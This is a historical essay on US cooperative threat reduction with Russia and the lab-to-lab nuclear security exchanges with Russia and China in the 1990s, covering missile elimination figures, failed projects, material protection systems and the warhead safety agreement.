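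Most of the money went to American companies. At first they supplied equipment such as cranes and cutting tools, and later they ran whole projects. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) gives enough detail about one of these, the elimination of Russia's SS-24 missiles, to show how a project was supposed to go:

1. Russia asks for help with missiles that it has to eliminate. Under the umbrella agreement, the two governments sign a second agreement on the type and amount of aid, which they amend as they add money. The Defense Department tells Congress at least 15 days before it commits funds.
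2. Both sides write down their duties. In a plan for one type of Russian missile, the Americans promised to build storage for the missiles and the Russians promised a delivery schedule. Either side could halt work if the other failed to do its part.
3. The department hires an American contractor, which works through subcontractors. It divides the project into phases, and a senior official has to approve each new phase before more money goes out.
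4. Workers take the missiles apart, including their engines. Project managers talk to the contractors every week and visit the site.
5. The department checks the work against the arms control treaty's rules for elimination, a deadline and a budget. It wanted all the SS-24s gone by March 2008 and would accept August 2008 at the latest.

Much of this procedure dates from 2003, after two expensive failures. That year the department dropped a similar project in Ukraine because it thought the Ukrainians' preferred way of destroying the missiles was too risky.

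American auditors could also inspect the equipment in Russia, but only three times a year, with 30 days' notice and at no more than two sites at once.

### What the program achieved

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives totals from shortly before the agreement covering the program in Russia expired:

| Item | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by 31 May 2013 |
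|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |

The program also supported 616 train shipments of warheads and improved security at 24 storage sites.

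The warhead figure is the least impressive of these, because deactivating a warhead only takes it out of service. By 2001 the program had not led to the verified dismantlement of any warheads. American officials said this had never been its purpose, and Russian officials said they could take their own warheads apart. The destruction of missiles, silos and submarines is much easier to verify, since an inspector can look at the wreckage without learning how a bomb works.

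It is also unclear how much of this Russia would have done without the aid. Russia began cutting its forces under START I before much aid arrived, and in 1995 GAO found that the program's "material impact" had generally been limited. But that was early in the program, which had helped eliminate about 570 intercontinental missiles by January 2005 and 926 by 2013.

The removal of all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan was probably the program's biggest success, though this too is disputed. All three had promised in 1992 to give up their weapons, then hesitated, partly because of the cost of dismantling missiles and bases. After the Clinton administration offered to help pay, they joined the NPT as non-nuclear states and sent the warheads to Russia. Critics pointed out that the United States had spent very little in these countries by then. But a government can act on a promise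 of money before the money comes, and the promises were quite specific. Several of the new states had laws against disbanding a military unit until its retiring officers had housing, so the United States paid for it. Congress later banned this, and some members said that American veterans needed homes too.

### Buying the uranium

Sometimes the simplest way to secure nuclear material was to move it to another country. In Project Sapphire, in 1994, an American team packed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan, and military aircraft flew it to the United States for storage at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. This was enough for about 20 bombs, by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. Removing the uranium meant the United States did not have to keep inspecting a foreign warehouse or worry about whether its guards had been paid.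 In 1998 the United States and Britain moved a much smaller amount from Georgia to Scotland.

This could not work for Russia, which had far too much uranium and did not intend to give it away. In a separate agreement in February 1993, the United States committed to buy the uranium from 500 tonnes of highly enriched material from Russian weapons. Russia diluted it first, and American power stations used it as fuel. The purchase gave Russia a commercial reason to use up bomb material. For example, mixing one tonne of 90 percent enriched uranium with 26 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, gives 27 tonnes at about 4 percent. Reactors can use this mixture, but it would have to be enriched again to make a bomb.

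### The rocket fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk

Russia had to drain the fuel from its old missiles before it could scrap them. In the early 1990s its officials said their storage tanks were full and asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel, and 123,000 tonnes of the oxidizers that burn with it. The United States first offered incinerators, then decided to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would turn the heptyl into commercial products.

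In January 2002, when the US-funded plant for disposing of heptyl, a missile fuel, was almost ready, Russian officials disclosed that little heptyl was left because Russia had used it to launch satellites. *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, 2002) puts spending on the plant and on designs for an oxidizer plant at $95.5 million. Maintaining and guarding the unused plant cost another $197,000 a month. In 2003 the Pentagon decided to dismantle the plant for parts.

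The Americans had plenty of warning that Russia's space program would use some of the heptyl. Russian officials told them so in 1992, though they guessed it would take only 3,000 tonnes. In 1993 the United States signed an agreement that let Russia sell satellite launches to foreign customers. From 1995 to mid-2002 Russia launched 102 heptyl-fueled rockets, which burned about 12,500 tonnes, and engine tests probably used a good deal more.

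The agreements did not oblige Russia to deliver the fuel. The Americans were dealing with the Russian space agency, but the heptyl belonged to the Ministry of Defense, and the Americans had never asked for the right to measure what was in the tanks. When auditors inspected the American-supplied containers, they checked the serial numbers and relied on their Russian escorts to say what was inside. The space agency's project manager said he had learned only in December 2001 that the fuel was going to rockets. He put 75 percent of the blame for not telling the Americans on the ministry and 25 percent on his agency.

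The only loss was money, since Russia did get rid of the fuel and nobody put it back into missiles. The other big failure wasted more. The United States spent $99.7 million on a plant to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors, first planned for Perm and then for Votkinsk. Residents protested in both places, and in January 2003 Russia announced that the regional government had refused to provide the land. Again, the agreement had not made Russia responsible for getting the permits. Together the two projects cost almost $200 million, roughly 4 percent of what Congress had authorized for the program by 2005.

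### Who could look inside Mayak?

The United States built a storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, so that a shortage of space would not hold up dismantling. It cost about $335 million and was finished in December 2003. American negotiators wanted Russia to show that the material came from weapons, that it was safe and secure, and that it would not go into new weapons, but they did not obtain the right to inspect what went into the building.

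*Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003), from the Defense Department's Office of the Inspector General, counts 17 rounds of talks on this by July 2003. The two sides had worked out procedures for safety and reuse by 1999, but they never agreed on how to show that the material came from weapons. This was probably the hardest point, because measuring plutonium closely enough to prove its origin may reveal something about the warhead. The Americans then asked only for proof that the material was weapons-grade, but by mid-2005 they still had no signed agreement.

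The Americans had also weakened their own position by paying for construction without an agreement. A congressional committee had warned in 1997 that this would happen. In January 2003, when the Americans asked for a written commitment to use the store, Russian officials answered that the building was already 90 percent complete and that no amendment was necessary.

Russia also planned to leave most of the store empty. The building had room for 25,344 containers, but Russia intended to store only 6,250, filled with plutonium. Most of the remaining space had been meant for highly enriched uranium, which Russia was now diluting and selling to the United States. The American program to buy this uranium had removed much of the need for the American storage program. The officials in charge could not explain how the building's size was chosen.

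### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

In 1996 Representative Gerald Solomon argued that American aid was "freeing up other money" and letting Russia build new missiles while the United States paid to scrap the old ones. Russia was developing a new missile, the SS-27, and digging a huge underground complex in the Urals. Solomon's amendment to make the aid depend on Russian behavior failed 220 to 202.

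Supporters replied that Russia received equipment and services, not cash. This is a good answer to fears of embezzlement but not to Solomon's objection. If Russia had been about to spend $100 million on cutting up missiles and the United States did the work instead, Russia would have $100 million for something else. Solomon's objection therefore depends on whether Russia would have paid for the work itself.

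The aid may well have saved Russia money on missiles covered by START I. The Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably afford to meet the treaty's limits alone, though it said that aid made the process faster and safer. Supporters also claimed that without aid Russia would leave its old missiles in place and keep modernizing. These claims can't both be fully true of the same missiles, and to the extent that the first is right, Russia saved money. The aid is less likely to have saved Russia money on Mayak or the rocket fuel plant, which it probably would not have built on its own.

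The savings can't have been large. By January 2001 the program had spent about $1.06 billion on projects in Russia, or around $120 million a year, much of it on American contractors who presumably charged more than Russian ones would have. By comparison, the United States was spending about $8 billion a year on its own strategic forces. Building the SS-27 was also less of an abuse than critics described. It carried one warhead, and American negotiators had long wanted Russia to replace its multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones, which are less useful for a surprise attack.

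The best evidence for Solomon's argument is the case of heptyl, a missile fuel. The United States supplied almost $40 million worth of railcars, tank containers and cranes to move and store missile fuel, and the Russian Defense Ministry then sold fuel to a rocket company. There is no sign that the proceeds went into weapons, but the Pentagon's auditors wanted Russia to spend them on threat reduction. The uranium purchase fits his argument better than the aid does, because Russia received money and the ministry involved also built its warheads. But Russia gave up enough material for thousands of bombs in return.

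On balance, the aid probably freed a little Russian money, but too little to decide whether Russia built a new missile.

### Blankets and railcars

Some of the earliest aid protected warheads on their way back to Russia. The United States provided bulletproof Kevlar blankets, strong containers, and railcars that let guards monitor a shipment. Heather Wilson, a former White House official, complained that the list came largely from cocktail party conversation with the Russian delegation. The American weapons scientists remember the aid as a prompt answer to urgent Russian requests. Both accounts could be true, and the requests probably didn't involve secrets if Russian officials raised them at a party.

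To make a bullet-resistant blanket, an American engineer has to know roughly how big the container is and what sort of bullet to stop. For a railcar, the engineer also needs to know the weight of the load. Russian soldiers can then do the packing with no Americans present. But an advanced lock can expose both countries' designs, because it has to fit inside the warhead. While a bad blanket leaves a warhead no worse off than before, a lock is a bigger risk for the recipient because a rival might have built in a hidden way to disable the weapon.

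Foreign equipment still aroused suspicion in Russia. The environmental group Bellona reported that some American security equipment for Russian sites sat in unopened crates. A source in Russia's security service said the shipments might contain spying devices. Russia also did not want Pentagon inspectors at its secret sites, so officials discussed accepting a Polaroid of someone standing in front of the new fence with that day's newspaper. Russia took more than 18 months to sign one agreement on warhead transport and security because it did not want to reveal the locations of storage sites it planned to close.

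Some of the warheads waiting for Russian workers to dismantle them had passed their certified lifetimes, and blankets and fences could not improve their condition. Russian weapons scientists wanted to discuss that danger directly with their American counterparts.

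## Joint work between American and Russian weapons laboratories

Russian weapons scientists had tried to work with Americans for several years before they asked for help with old warheads. Contacts at the 1988 tests and at physics conferences led to lab-to-lab cooperation, or direct joint work between two states' nuclear weapons laboratories with their governments' permission. The first joint experiments were on magnetic fields and did not improve warhead safety.

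Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives in American weapons, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. Their Russian counterparts were in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Moscow. Sarov and Snezhinsk were closed cities that did not appear on Soviet maps.

### The directors' visits

In June 1989 Alexander Pavlovskii, a physicist at Sarov, wrote to Max Fowler of Los Alamos to suggest a joint program on very strong magnetic fields. Fowler had no way to respond, according to Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among the American participants. In August 1990 scientists at Snezhinsk gave American visitors a list of 13 possible topics for joint work. In September 1991 a group from Sarov brought an American physicist in Moscow a signed proposal for joint fusion research, with spaces for Siegfried Hecker and others at Los Alamos to sign.

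John Shaner, a Los Alamos physicist, had drawn up a cautious plan in December 1990. The laboratory directors would first visit each other, then agree on topics and procedures, then hold technical talks, and only then start joint projects. Hecker sent it to the National Security Council, which was busy with the Gulf War, and heard nothing for about nine months.

The Soviet collapse changed officials' minds. In *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Hecker recalls a December 1991 meeting at which the energy secretary, James Watkins, told the laboratory directors that President Bush feared Soviet weapons scientists would leave for countries such as Iraq or North Korea. Hecker suggested asking the Russian directors how to keep their people at home, and Watkins told him to do so. In Moscow, Viktor Mikhailov got permission directly from President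 Boris Yeltsin. By the end of February 1992, the directors of Sarov and Snezhinsk had toured the American laboratories, and Hecker and John Nuckolls of Livermore had visited both Russian cities. Sandia's director declined a late invitation because his staff thought the political risk in Congress was too high.

### Why they began with physics

Pavlovskii and Fowler both made strong magnetic fields by creating an ordinary field inside a metal tube and crushing the tube with explosives. The field cannot quickly escape through the metal, so it gets stronger as the tube shrinks. If the tube's radius falls to a tenth, its cross-section falls to a hundredth and the field becomes up to a hundred times stronger. Fowler's group had reported fields of 10 to 15 million gauss in 1960, compared with about half a gauss for the Earth's field.

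This was a suitable subject for a first project because both sides had published on it for decades. In the early 1980s, the US Air Force had asked Los Alamos to copy one of Pavlovskii's generators. Pavlovskii attended a talk about the results, and his awkward questions led Fowler to admit the copying. Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans hadn't just ordered one from Sarov.

Each side wanted something besides physics. American visitors reported that the Russian scientists hoped a link with Los Alamos would give them credibility at home and help them get money from their government. Hecker admits that at first he mostly wanted to learn about the Russian weapons complex, which American intelligence had spent heavily to understand.

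Joint experiments on magnetic fields began in the fall of 1993 and continued for fifteen years, according to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016) reports that Los Alamos and Sarov together produced more than 400 papers and conference presentations.

Hecker argues in his *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate*, the two-volume history he edited, that science built the trust that later made security work possible. This is probably right, but science was not the only source of trust. Some Los Alamos staff who later worked on guarding nuclear material got to know their Sarov colleagues while planning a storage site for the slower government program.

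The physics was unclassified, but it still had some value for weapons. Lev Ryabev, a former first deputy minister of atomic energy, says in Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that it offered no practical solutions for warheads, but that it deepened Russian understanding of basic science and had a positive effect on the people who looked after Russia's weapons. The Clinton administration accepted this, and a presidential directive of March 1996 said that one aim of cooperation was to keep the scientists responsible for both countries' arsenals competent. Both governments wanted a ban on nuclear tests, and under a ban they would need people who could notice dangerous changes in aging warheads. Ryabev told an American official that people were his greatest worry about maintaining the Russian arsenal without tests.

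The United States refused to provide fast computers, which weapons designers can use to simulate explosions. After a meeting with the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, Mikhailov's side believed she had promised the computers. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, and the Russians resented the refusal for years.

### Counting and guarding nuclear material

Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) means guarding, monitoring and measuring nuclear material to prevent or detect theft. The Black Vault's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (2020), a declassified document from November 1994, judged that few if any Russian systems would meet American-style standards. It added that Soviet designers had often had American spies and saboteurs in mind when they built the systems Americans were now offering to improve.

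The Pentagon and the Russian atomic energy ministry signed an agreement on material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) in 1993, but the government program made very little progress. After reports of thefts, the Senate Armed Services Committee pressed Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, to speed up the work. Augustson and Phillips (1996) recount in *Russian-American MPC&A* that two days later Curtis asked Hecker whether Los Alamos could do anything, and found $2 million for the work. In June 1994 a small group from Los Alamos went to Sarov and signed six contracts in two days.

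The first product was a model storage site with 39 connected systems, about half of them Russian. The Americans gave money, advice and equipment, while Sarov's engineers designed and built it. It worked like this:

1. Workers pass radiation and metal detectors. A machine identifies each person by palm, badge and personal number. Managers go to an office, from which they can watch the material but not touch it.
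2. Two material handlers and a security officer must identify themselves together to get the key to a room, and the managers must have approved the visit.
3. When a container arrives, the team compares its bar code with the paperwork, weighs it and inspects its seal. They also measure its "radiation passport", a rough record of the gamma rays and neutrons that it gives off. This would expose a thief who had swapped the container for a dummy of the same weight.
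4. Before moving the container, the team enters its destination in a computer and scans the bar code, which starts a timer. An alarm sounds if the container does not reach the next room in time.
5. If workers repack the material, they take a more precise gamma-ray measurement, which shows the proportions of the different isotopes. Combined with a neutron count, it gives the mass of each one.
6. In the vault, each container stands on a tray that senses its weight, and computers check the camera images for movement.

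The model was running by January 1995. It protected no real material, but it showed officials what was possible. In May Mikhailov had it moved to a conference room next to his office in Moscow, where more than a hundred Russian and American visitors saw it in one day.

A reactor laboratory at Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, had eight tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in tens of thousands of small metal-clad disks. The cladding blocked enough radiation that a thief could carry a few in his pockets. The team installed a detector at the building entrance that could pick up a single disk, and another at the outer fence for vehicles. A Russian company run by former Sarov scientists supplied a "people trap", which checks a worker's identity and weight and locks in anyone who breaks the rules. The workers also began putting a bar code on every disk, a job they expected to take three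 years.

At the Kurchatov Institute, a reactor research center in Moscow, the problem was more basic. Two experimental reactors in Building 116 used thousands of pellets and baseball-sized "pebbles", each containing a few grams of nuclear material. Workers cut down the bushes and trees that blocked the view, put up strong fences, and sealed the windows and all but one entrance. They also made a complete inventory. In December 1994, a few months after signing its contracts, Kurchatov became the first Russian institute to demonstrate its new protection.

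Kurchatov had designed reactors for the Russian navy, and after naval officers visited Building 116 in February 1996, the navy joined the program too. The work later reached navy and strategic rocket force sites that stored warheads. Roth writes that the navy admitted only a few Americans at first and insisted that they keep the project secret, even from colleagues at their own laboratories who were outside the program.

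The budget grew from $2 million in 1994 to $15 million in 1995 and $45 million in 1996. *Nuclear Materials*, part of the Lab-to-Lab website that accompanies Hecker's book, estimates that the United States spent roughly $4 billion over twenty years. It also estimates that the program strengthened protection at hundreds of locations holding hundreds of tons of material, and that about 10,000 people took training courses. These totals include later government work and improvements that Russia partly paid for.

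The laboratory channel was clearly faster at first. It went from signed contracts to a working model in about seven months, whereas the government channel's storage facility at Mayak was not finished until 2003. The comparison slightly overstates the laboratories' advantage, since a model without plutonium is much easier to agree on than a real storage facility. But the laboratories also had a better method. They paid Russian institutes directly for specific products, and they split the money roughly equally between Russian salaries, American salaries and equipment. A typical Russian weapons scientist earned $30 to $50 a month in 1996, so even a small contract made a difference. The Russians could also show their own officials a system they had built themselves.

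### What the warhead agreement allowed

Progress on warheads was slower. In December 1992 Rady Ilkaev of Sarov was at Los Alamos to discuss plans for storing nuclear material. His delegation asked for a separate meeting, where they said that certain problems might slow the dismantling of warheads and that some cooperation might help. Paul White of Los Alamos reported this to Washington, which took months to respond.

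Roger Hagengruber, a vice president of Sandia, took $1 million from the laboratory's weapons budget for joint work with the Russians, especially on weapon safety. The State Department approved joint seminars on subjects such as accident-resistant containers and hazardous materials. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total. O'Leary and Mikhailov signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) agreement in December 1994, and it was in effect from June 1995 until 2005.

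The text, *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (1994), allows exchanges on three subjects:

- the safety and security of warheads and their materials during dismantlement;
- protecting warheads and their components "through external means";
- assessing what public sources reveal about warhead design, and recommending criteria for what to publish.

The last item is unusual. Two rivals agreed to consider together what other countries might learn about bomb design from published material.

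A steering committee approved the program. Its members came from the US Department of Energy, the Pentagon, and the Russian ministries of atomic energy and defense. It decided everything by consensus, so any of the four could block a project. The laboratories could exchange only unclassified information. Either side could mark information it shared as "sensitive", and the other then had to limit who saw it and get permission before passing it to a third country.

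Olga Vorontsova, who worked on the program at Sarov, sorted information into what the two sides could never exchange, what only American and Russian specialists could share, and what anyone could have. WSSX mostly dealt with information that only the specialists could share.

The agreement's wording left little room for work on locks, because it covered protection from outside and work during dismantlement, while a PAL sits inside a working warhead. None of the participants in the roundtable describes exchanging a lock design. They could discuss the problem that locks address, and the exchanges did cover human error and insider threats. Insider threats were a new worry for Russian specialists, who had found them unthinkable in Soviet times. In the early 1990s Arkady Brish, a veteran weapons engineer from the Moscow institute, lectured at Sandia. Mikhailov had told him to explain the general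 approach and leave out the details, much as John McNaughton had done when he described American locks in 1962.

Keeping to such limits took skill, because explaining an objection can reveal a secret. Evgeny Avrorin of Snezhinsk recalled that before the 1988 tests his side had struggled to explain its concerns about the measuring cables without disclosing sensitive information. Designing a storage container for pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, also raised delicate questions, because American engineers had to ask how big the Russian pits were and how much heat they gave off.

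The best result on dismantlement came at a workshop in Sarov in June 2000, where Livermore specialists explained how they used dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, to dissolve high explosive. In some warheads the explosive sticks to other parts, which makes the warheads dangerous to take apart. The Russian specialists said that the United States had "given us a gift". The advice could prevent an accident without revealing anything about how either country's bombs work. But the workshop was the first formal exchange on the dangers that Ilkaev's delegation had raised seven and a half years earlier.

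When the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added dismantlement in deliberately vague terms. The laboratories began studying transparency, meaning ways to prove, without revealing a warhead's design, that a country had taken it apart. They held dozens of workshops and ran many projects, but neither government used the methods. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk says the authorities turned down computer modeling of dismantlement. They also became unwilling to allow work on transparency, because specialists could not discuss it for long without getting specific.

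### Monitoring warheads in their containers

One of the most successful projects was the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), which Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies developed to check the condition of stored warheads inside their containers. Guards don't have to open a container to learn that something is wrong, and visitors can see that the system works without seeing the warhead.

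Sandia had a similar device called the T-1. The Moscow institute tested the T-1, and Sandia tested AMIS. Both systems worked and did much the same job. An outside engineer can look for faults in a finished system without seeing its software, so this kind of test reveals less than designing a system together.

A follow-up project, TOBOS (a Russian abbreviation for technologies for the safety of dangerous systems), took AMIS to the soldiers who would use it. The 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian Defense Ministry that looks after nuclear warheads, offered a research center in St. Petersburg as a test site. Engineers tested versions for storage buildings, trucks and trains. The Pentagon's threat reduction agency also took part, so the project involved military specialists from both countries, which was rare under WSSX. According to Andrey Sviridov of the Moscow institute, the Defense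 Ministry later introduced some of the technology at its own sites.

Russia built the equipment itself, so its officers had less reason to fear hidden spying devices, which they had feared in some American deliveries. Sandia and Sarov did similar work on electronic tags and seals. *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* describes field trials of systems that monitored storage sites remotely and reduced the need for people to go inside.

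### Money and intrusion

The WSSX agreement required each side to pay its own costs unless they agreed otherwise in writing. Russia could not afford this in the 1990s, and American money paid for most of the work, although Sarov financed some of its own projects. Vorontsova says this inequality hung over the relationship "like the sword of Damocles". The Americans had a funding problem too. Jerry Freedman, who managed part of the cooperation from Washington, could often find money for Russian specialists but struggled to pay for American ones.

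The contracts mattered a great deal to the Russian institutes. The Moscow institute proposed more than fifty topics when WSSX began and signed its first eight contracts in February 1995. Its director, Yuri Barmakov, admits that he and his colleagues started the work out of curiosity and a need for money. By the early 2000s the institute was better off and cared more about the science, but the American laboratories were doing less.

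The Russians complained mostly about how many Americans came and what they asked. The program spread to more American laboratories and to subjects such as arms control and creating civilian jobs, which worried the Russian atomic energy agency. Vorontsova remembers contracts getting smaller and more sensitive as 2005 approached. Hagengruber, who was proud of the early years, largely agrees. He says that American companies and former officials tried to profit from the relationship, and that too many visitors came for what the Russians called "nuclear tourism". He thinks this encouraged the Russian security service to take a harder line.

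Those complaints are fair, but some intrusion was unavoidable if Washington was going to pay, because Congress would hardly have kept funding fences and detectors that no American had seen. Russian officials were also strict from the start. In 1996, visitors to Sarov had to apply a month and a half ahead, and guards took their cameras and computers at the entrance.

### Did the cooperation prevent theft?

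The title *Doomed to Cooperate* comes from a remark by Ryabev, who said that the two countries were doomed to work on nuclear dangers together. Hecker argues in the book that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. He writes that there was no serious nuclear accident, that very little nuclear material was lost, that leaks of know-how were limited, and that there were "no nuclear weapons stolen, sold, or diverted". He gives much of the credit to the scientists who worked together.

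The timing doesn't fit this well. The most dangerous period was probably the first few years after the Soviet collapse, but in 1992 and 1993 the laboratories had not secured any Russian buildings. The first equipment to protect real material was installed at the end of 1994. When Augustson and Phillips wrote in 1996 that no known theft had involved enough material for a weapon, the program had made rapid progress at only three institutes. Something else must have protected most of Russia's material until then.

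Russian discipline is the most likely explanation. Armed Interior Ministry troops patrolled the forty miles of double fence around Sarov. The scientists inside were poor, but most were loyal to their country and knew what the material could do. Hecker himself credits Mikhailov and Vladimir Belugin, Sarov's director, with holding the nuclear complex together during the collapse. The Russian military kept custody of finished warheads and began letting Americans improve its storage sites only in the second half of the 1990s. There may also have been few serious buyers.

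It is also hard to know how much nuclear material went missing, because Russia had no complete inventory in the early 1990s. Police in Germany and elsewhere found small amounts of weapons-grade material then. "Minimal loss" is therefore a reasonable guess based on the thefts that came to light.

The case for the cooperation is stronger for later years. Fences and loyalty offer weak protection against a trusted employee who needs money. Bar codes, detectors and inventories added protection against that threat, which mattered more the longer Russian wages stayed low. Contracts also gave scientists a reason to stay in Russia, after President Bush had worried in 1991 that they would leave. Roth, an American specialist in nuclear security who was not part of the program, thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be significantly higher without it.

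The book relies on more than a hundred participants, who had good reason to think well of their own work. Hecker had planned it as a joint project with Avrorin and Ilkaev, to appear in English and Russian. In 2015 they told him that a single book was no longer politically possible, and they prepared a Russian edition with their own introductions. Still, several Russian contributors to Hecker's volumes praise the cooperation warmly, at a time when doing so could not have helped their careers. Vladimir Yuferev, a Sarov scientist who worked on the first MPC&A projects, also wrote in them that Russia's accounting for nuclear material still needed strengthening.

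## American and Chinese laboratory exchanges and the espionage scandal

While Los Alamos was working with the Russian laboratories, it was also trying to start a similar program with Chinese laboratories. The program with China stayed much smaller, and it collapsed in 1999, less than five years after the State Department approved it, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

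### China's request for locks

Harold Agnew, who had told the sentry at the German airfield to shoot the bomb, went on to direct Los Alamos. In 1982, after leaving the laboratory, he became the first Westerner to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew's hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyze. They also asked for help with coded locks (PALs), and he passed the request on. By his account, Department of Energy officials refused because they thought the NPT did not allow it.

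This was a weak reason, because China is one of the five states to which the treaty's ban on assistance does not apply. The Atomic Energy Act was a better objection, because it required an agreement for sharing weapon data. China was sharing intelligence on the Soviet Union with the United States in those years, but it had no such agreement.

The Chinese asked for PALs again after June 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) profiles Danny Stillman, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, who made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999, some after he retired. Stillman said the Chinese asked him for PALs on every trip. They told him that splits in the military during the Tiananmen crisis had shown them the danger of someone taking control of nuclear weapons without authority. PALs would help against a rebellious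 unit, but not against a split among the leaders themselves, like the one in Moscow in 1991.

Some Americans were bound to worry that Chinese engineers who studied a lock would learn how to defeat the ones on American weapons. The Chinese tried to address this concern by asking only for older technology. Their engineers would probably have learned little about the tamper protection in later locks from an early coded switch, but sharing one would have been riskier if some American weapons still used similar switches.

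Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official in the Clinton administration, remembered "a big debate" about how far to go. He thought the Chinese were sincere, but Washington eventually declined the request. According to Hecker, most officials there worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the nuclear and missile programs of Pakistan and North Korea. They could reasonably have feared that a lock given to China would end up in one of those countries.

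Coll reports that by the mid-1990s China had turned to Russia for PALs. Hecker and his colleagues suspected in 1994 that Russia had helped. If they were right, China got locks anyway, and the American refusal kept American locks secret but lost the United States a chance to find out how good the Chinese ones were. But the evidence for Russian help is thin. Hecker's review of Russian publications suggests that Russian and Chinese weapons institutes worked mostly on science relevant to weapons, and much less on security.

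### Visitors who were also collecting intelligence

China had good reason to be wary of its American visitors. Stillman saw nearly all of its secret nuclear weapons facilities, photographed them and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists. After each trip he told an American intelligence officer what he had learned. Three of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in June 1990 worked in intelligence.

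Their hosts knew this. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020), two of the visitors describe how the Chinese teased Robert Daniel, the Energy Department's intelligence chief, by asking him over dinner what he did for a living. Terry Hawkins, an intelligence analyst, tried to measure a test tunnel by counting his steps. A general noticed, smiled and offered to tell him the length. John Hopkins, a weapons physicist, discovered that his hotel room was bugged when his wife wished aloud for a glass of ice water and two minutes later a man brought one.

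The general's offer was valuable because the distance from a bomb to the tunnel entrance gives some idea of its yield. According to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what the visitors learned about the tunnels' depth and geology later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely. Hopkins thinks the Chinese wanted to show how capable they were, since weapons can deter other countries only if those countries know about them. They also hoped to work with the Americans.

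Gary Schmitt, a former intelligence analyst at the White House, argued that the Americans were fooling themselves if they thought weapons scientists could hold such exchanges without giving something away. Other skeptics added that the United States had more to lose because its program was ahead. The worry is sensible in general, but on these trips most of the information seems to have gone to the Americans. The evidence for this comes mainly from the travelers and their colleagues, who would be reluctant to admit a leak.

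### The official program

In February 1994 Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had arranged many of the American visits, brought five people from the Chinese weapons program to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They included General Qian Shaojun, a senior defense official, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. Because Americans had seen Lop Nur, the visitors asked to see the Nevada test site, but the Department of Energy refused.

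Hecker, still director of Los Alamos, went to China twice that year. He and his colleagues concluded that China kept its weapons safe mostly through careful handling. Its warheads apparently weren't designed to be one-point safe and didn't contain insensitive high explosive. Chinese scientists were interested in discussing weapon safety, and Hecker wanted to start with basic physics and work up to it. The State Department approved a program in July 1994 but limited it at first to arms control and nonproliferation.

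China improved its warheads without American help. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose work Hecker cites, writes that China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosive in a July 1996 nuclear test. He also describes an October 1994 test that proved the main principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. Hecker was visiting the academy the week of the 1994 test and did not know about it.

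A committee from six American agencies had to approve every topic. Prindle (1998) explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that each country paid its own costs, whereas American money had supported most of the work in Russia. The American side had about two people at each of the three laboratories.

Workshops began in the 1996 fiscal year. In August 1997, 18 scientists traveled 28 hours from the academy's main site in Sichuan to Beijing for a workshop on export controls. The Americans explained how weapons scientists help their government decide which equipment companies should not sell abroad. The Chinese cabinet issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week. An academy representative said afterward that the Chinese government would have to listen to its experts too.

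China turned down some projects, including an American proposal to record seismic waves from mine blasts in both countries so that test-ban monitors would not mistake the blasts for nuclear tests. China's test-site institute feared that the data might help someone work out the yields of its past tests. The concern was plausible, since data on how the rock carries seismic waves had improved American estimates of Soviet yields.

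The biggest project was a demonstration of MPC&A equipment in the summer of 1998, in a vault-like room at a civilian institute near Beijing. The Americans provided sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. The Chinese provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it, including neutron coincidence counters. When an atom splits, it usually releases several neutrons at almost the same moment. A coincidence counter records neutrons that arrive together, and their rate indicates how much plutonium is in a container. Uranium rarely splits by itself, so another type of counter bombards it with neutrons first.

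The week-long demonstration was meant to show officials how such a system worked. In June 1998 the academy's scientists had not finished reviewing a joint glossary of terms for protecting nuclear material. In late 1998 the organizers were only beginning to plan how to introduce one of the system's techniques at a Chinese fuel factory.

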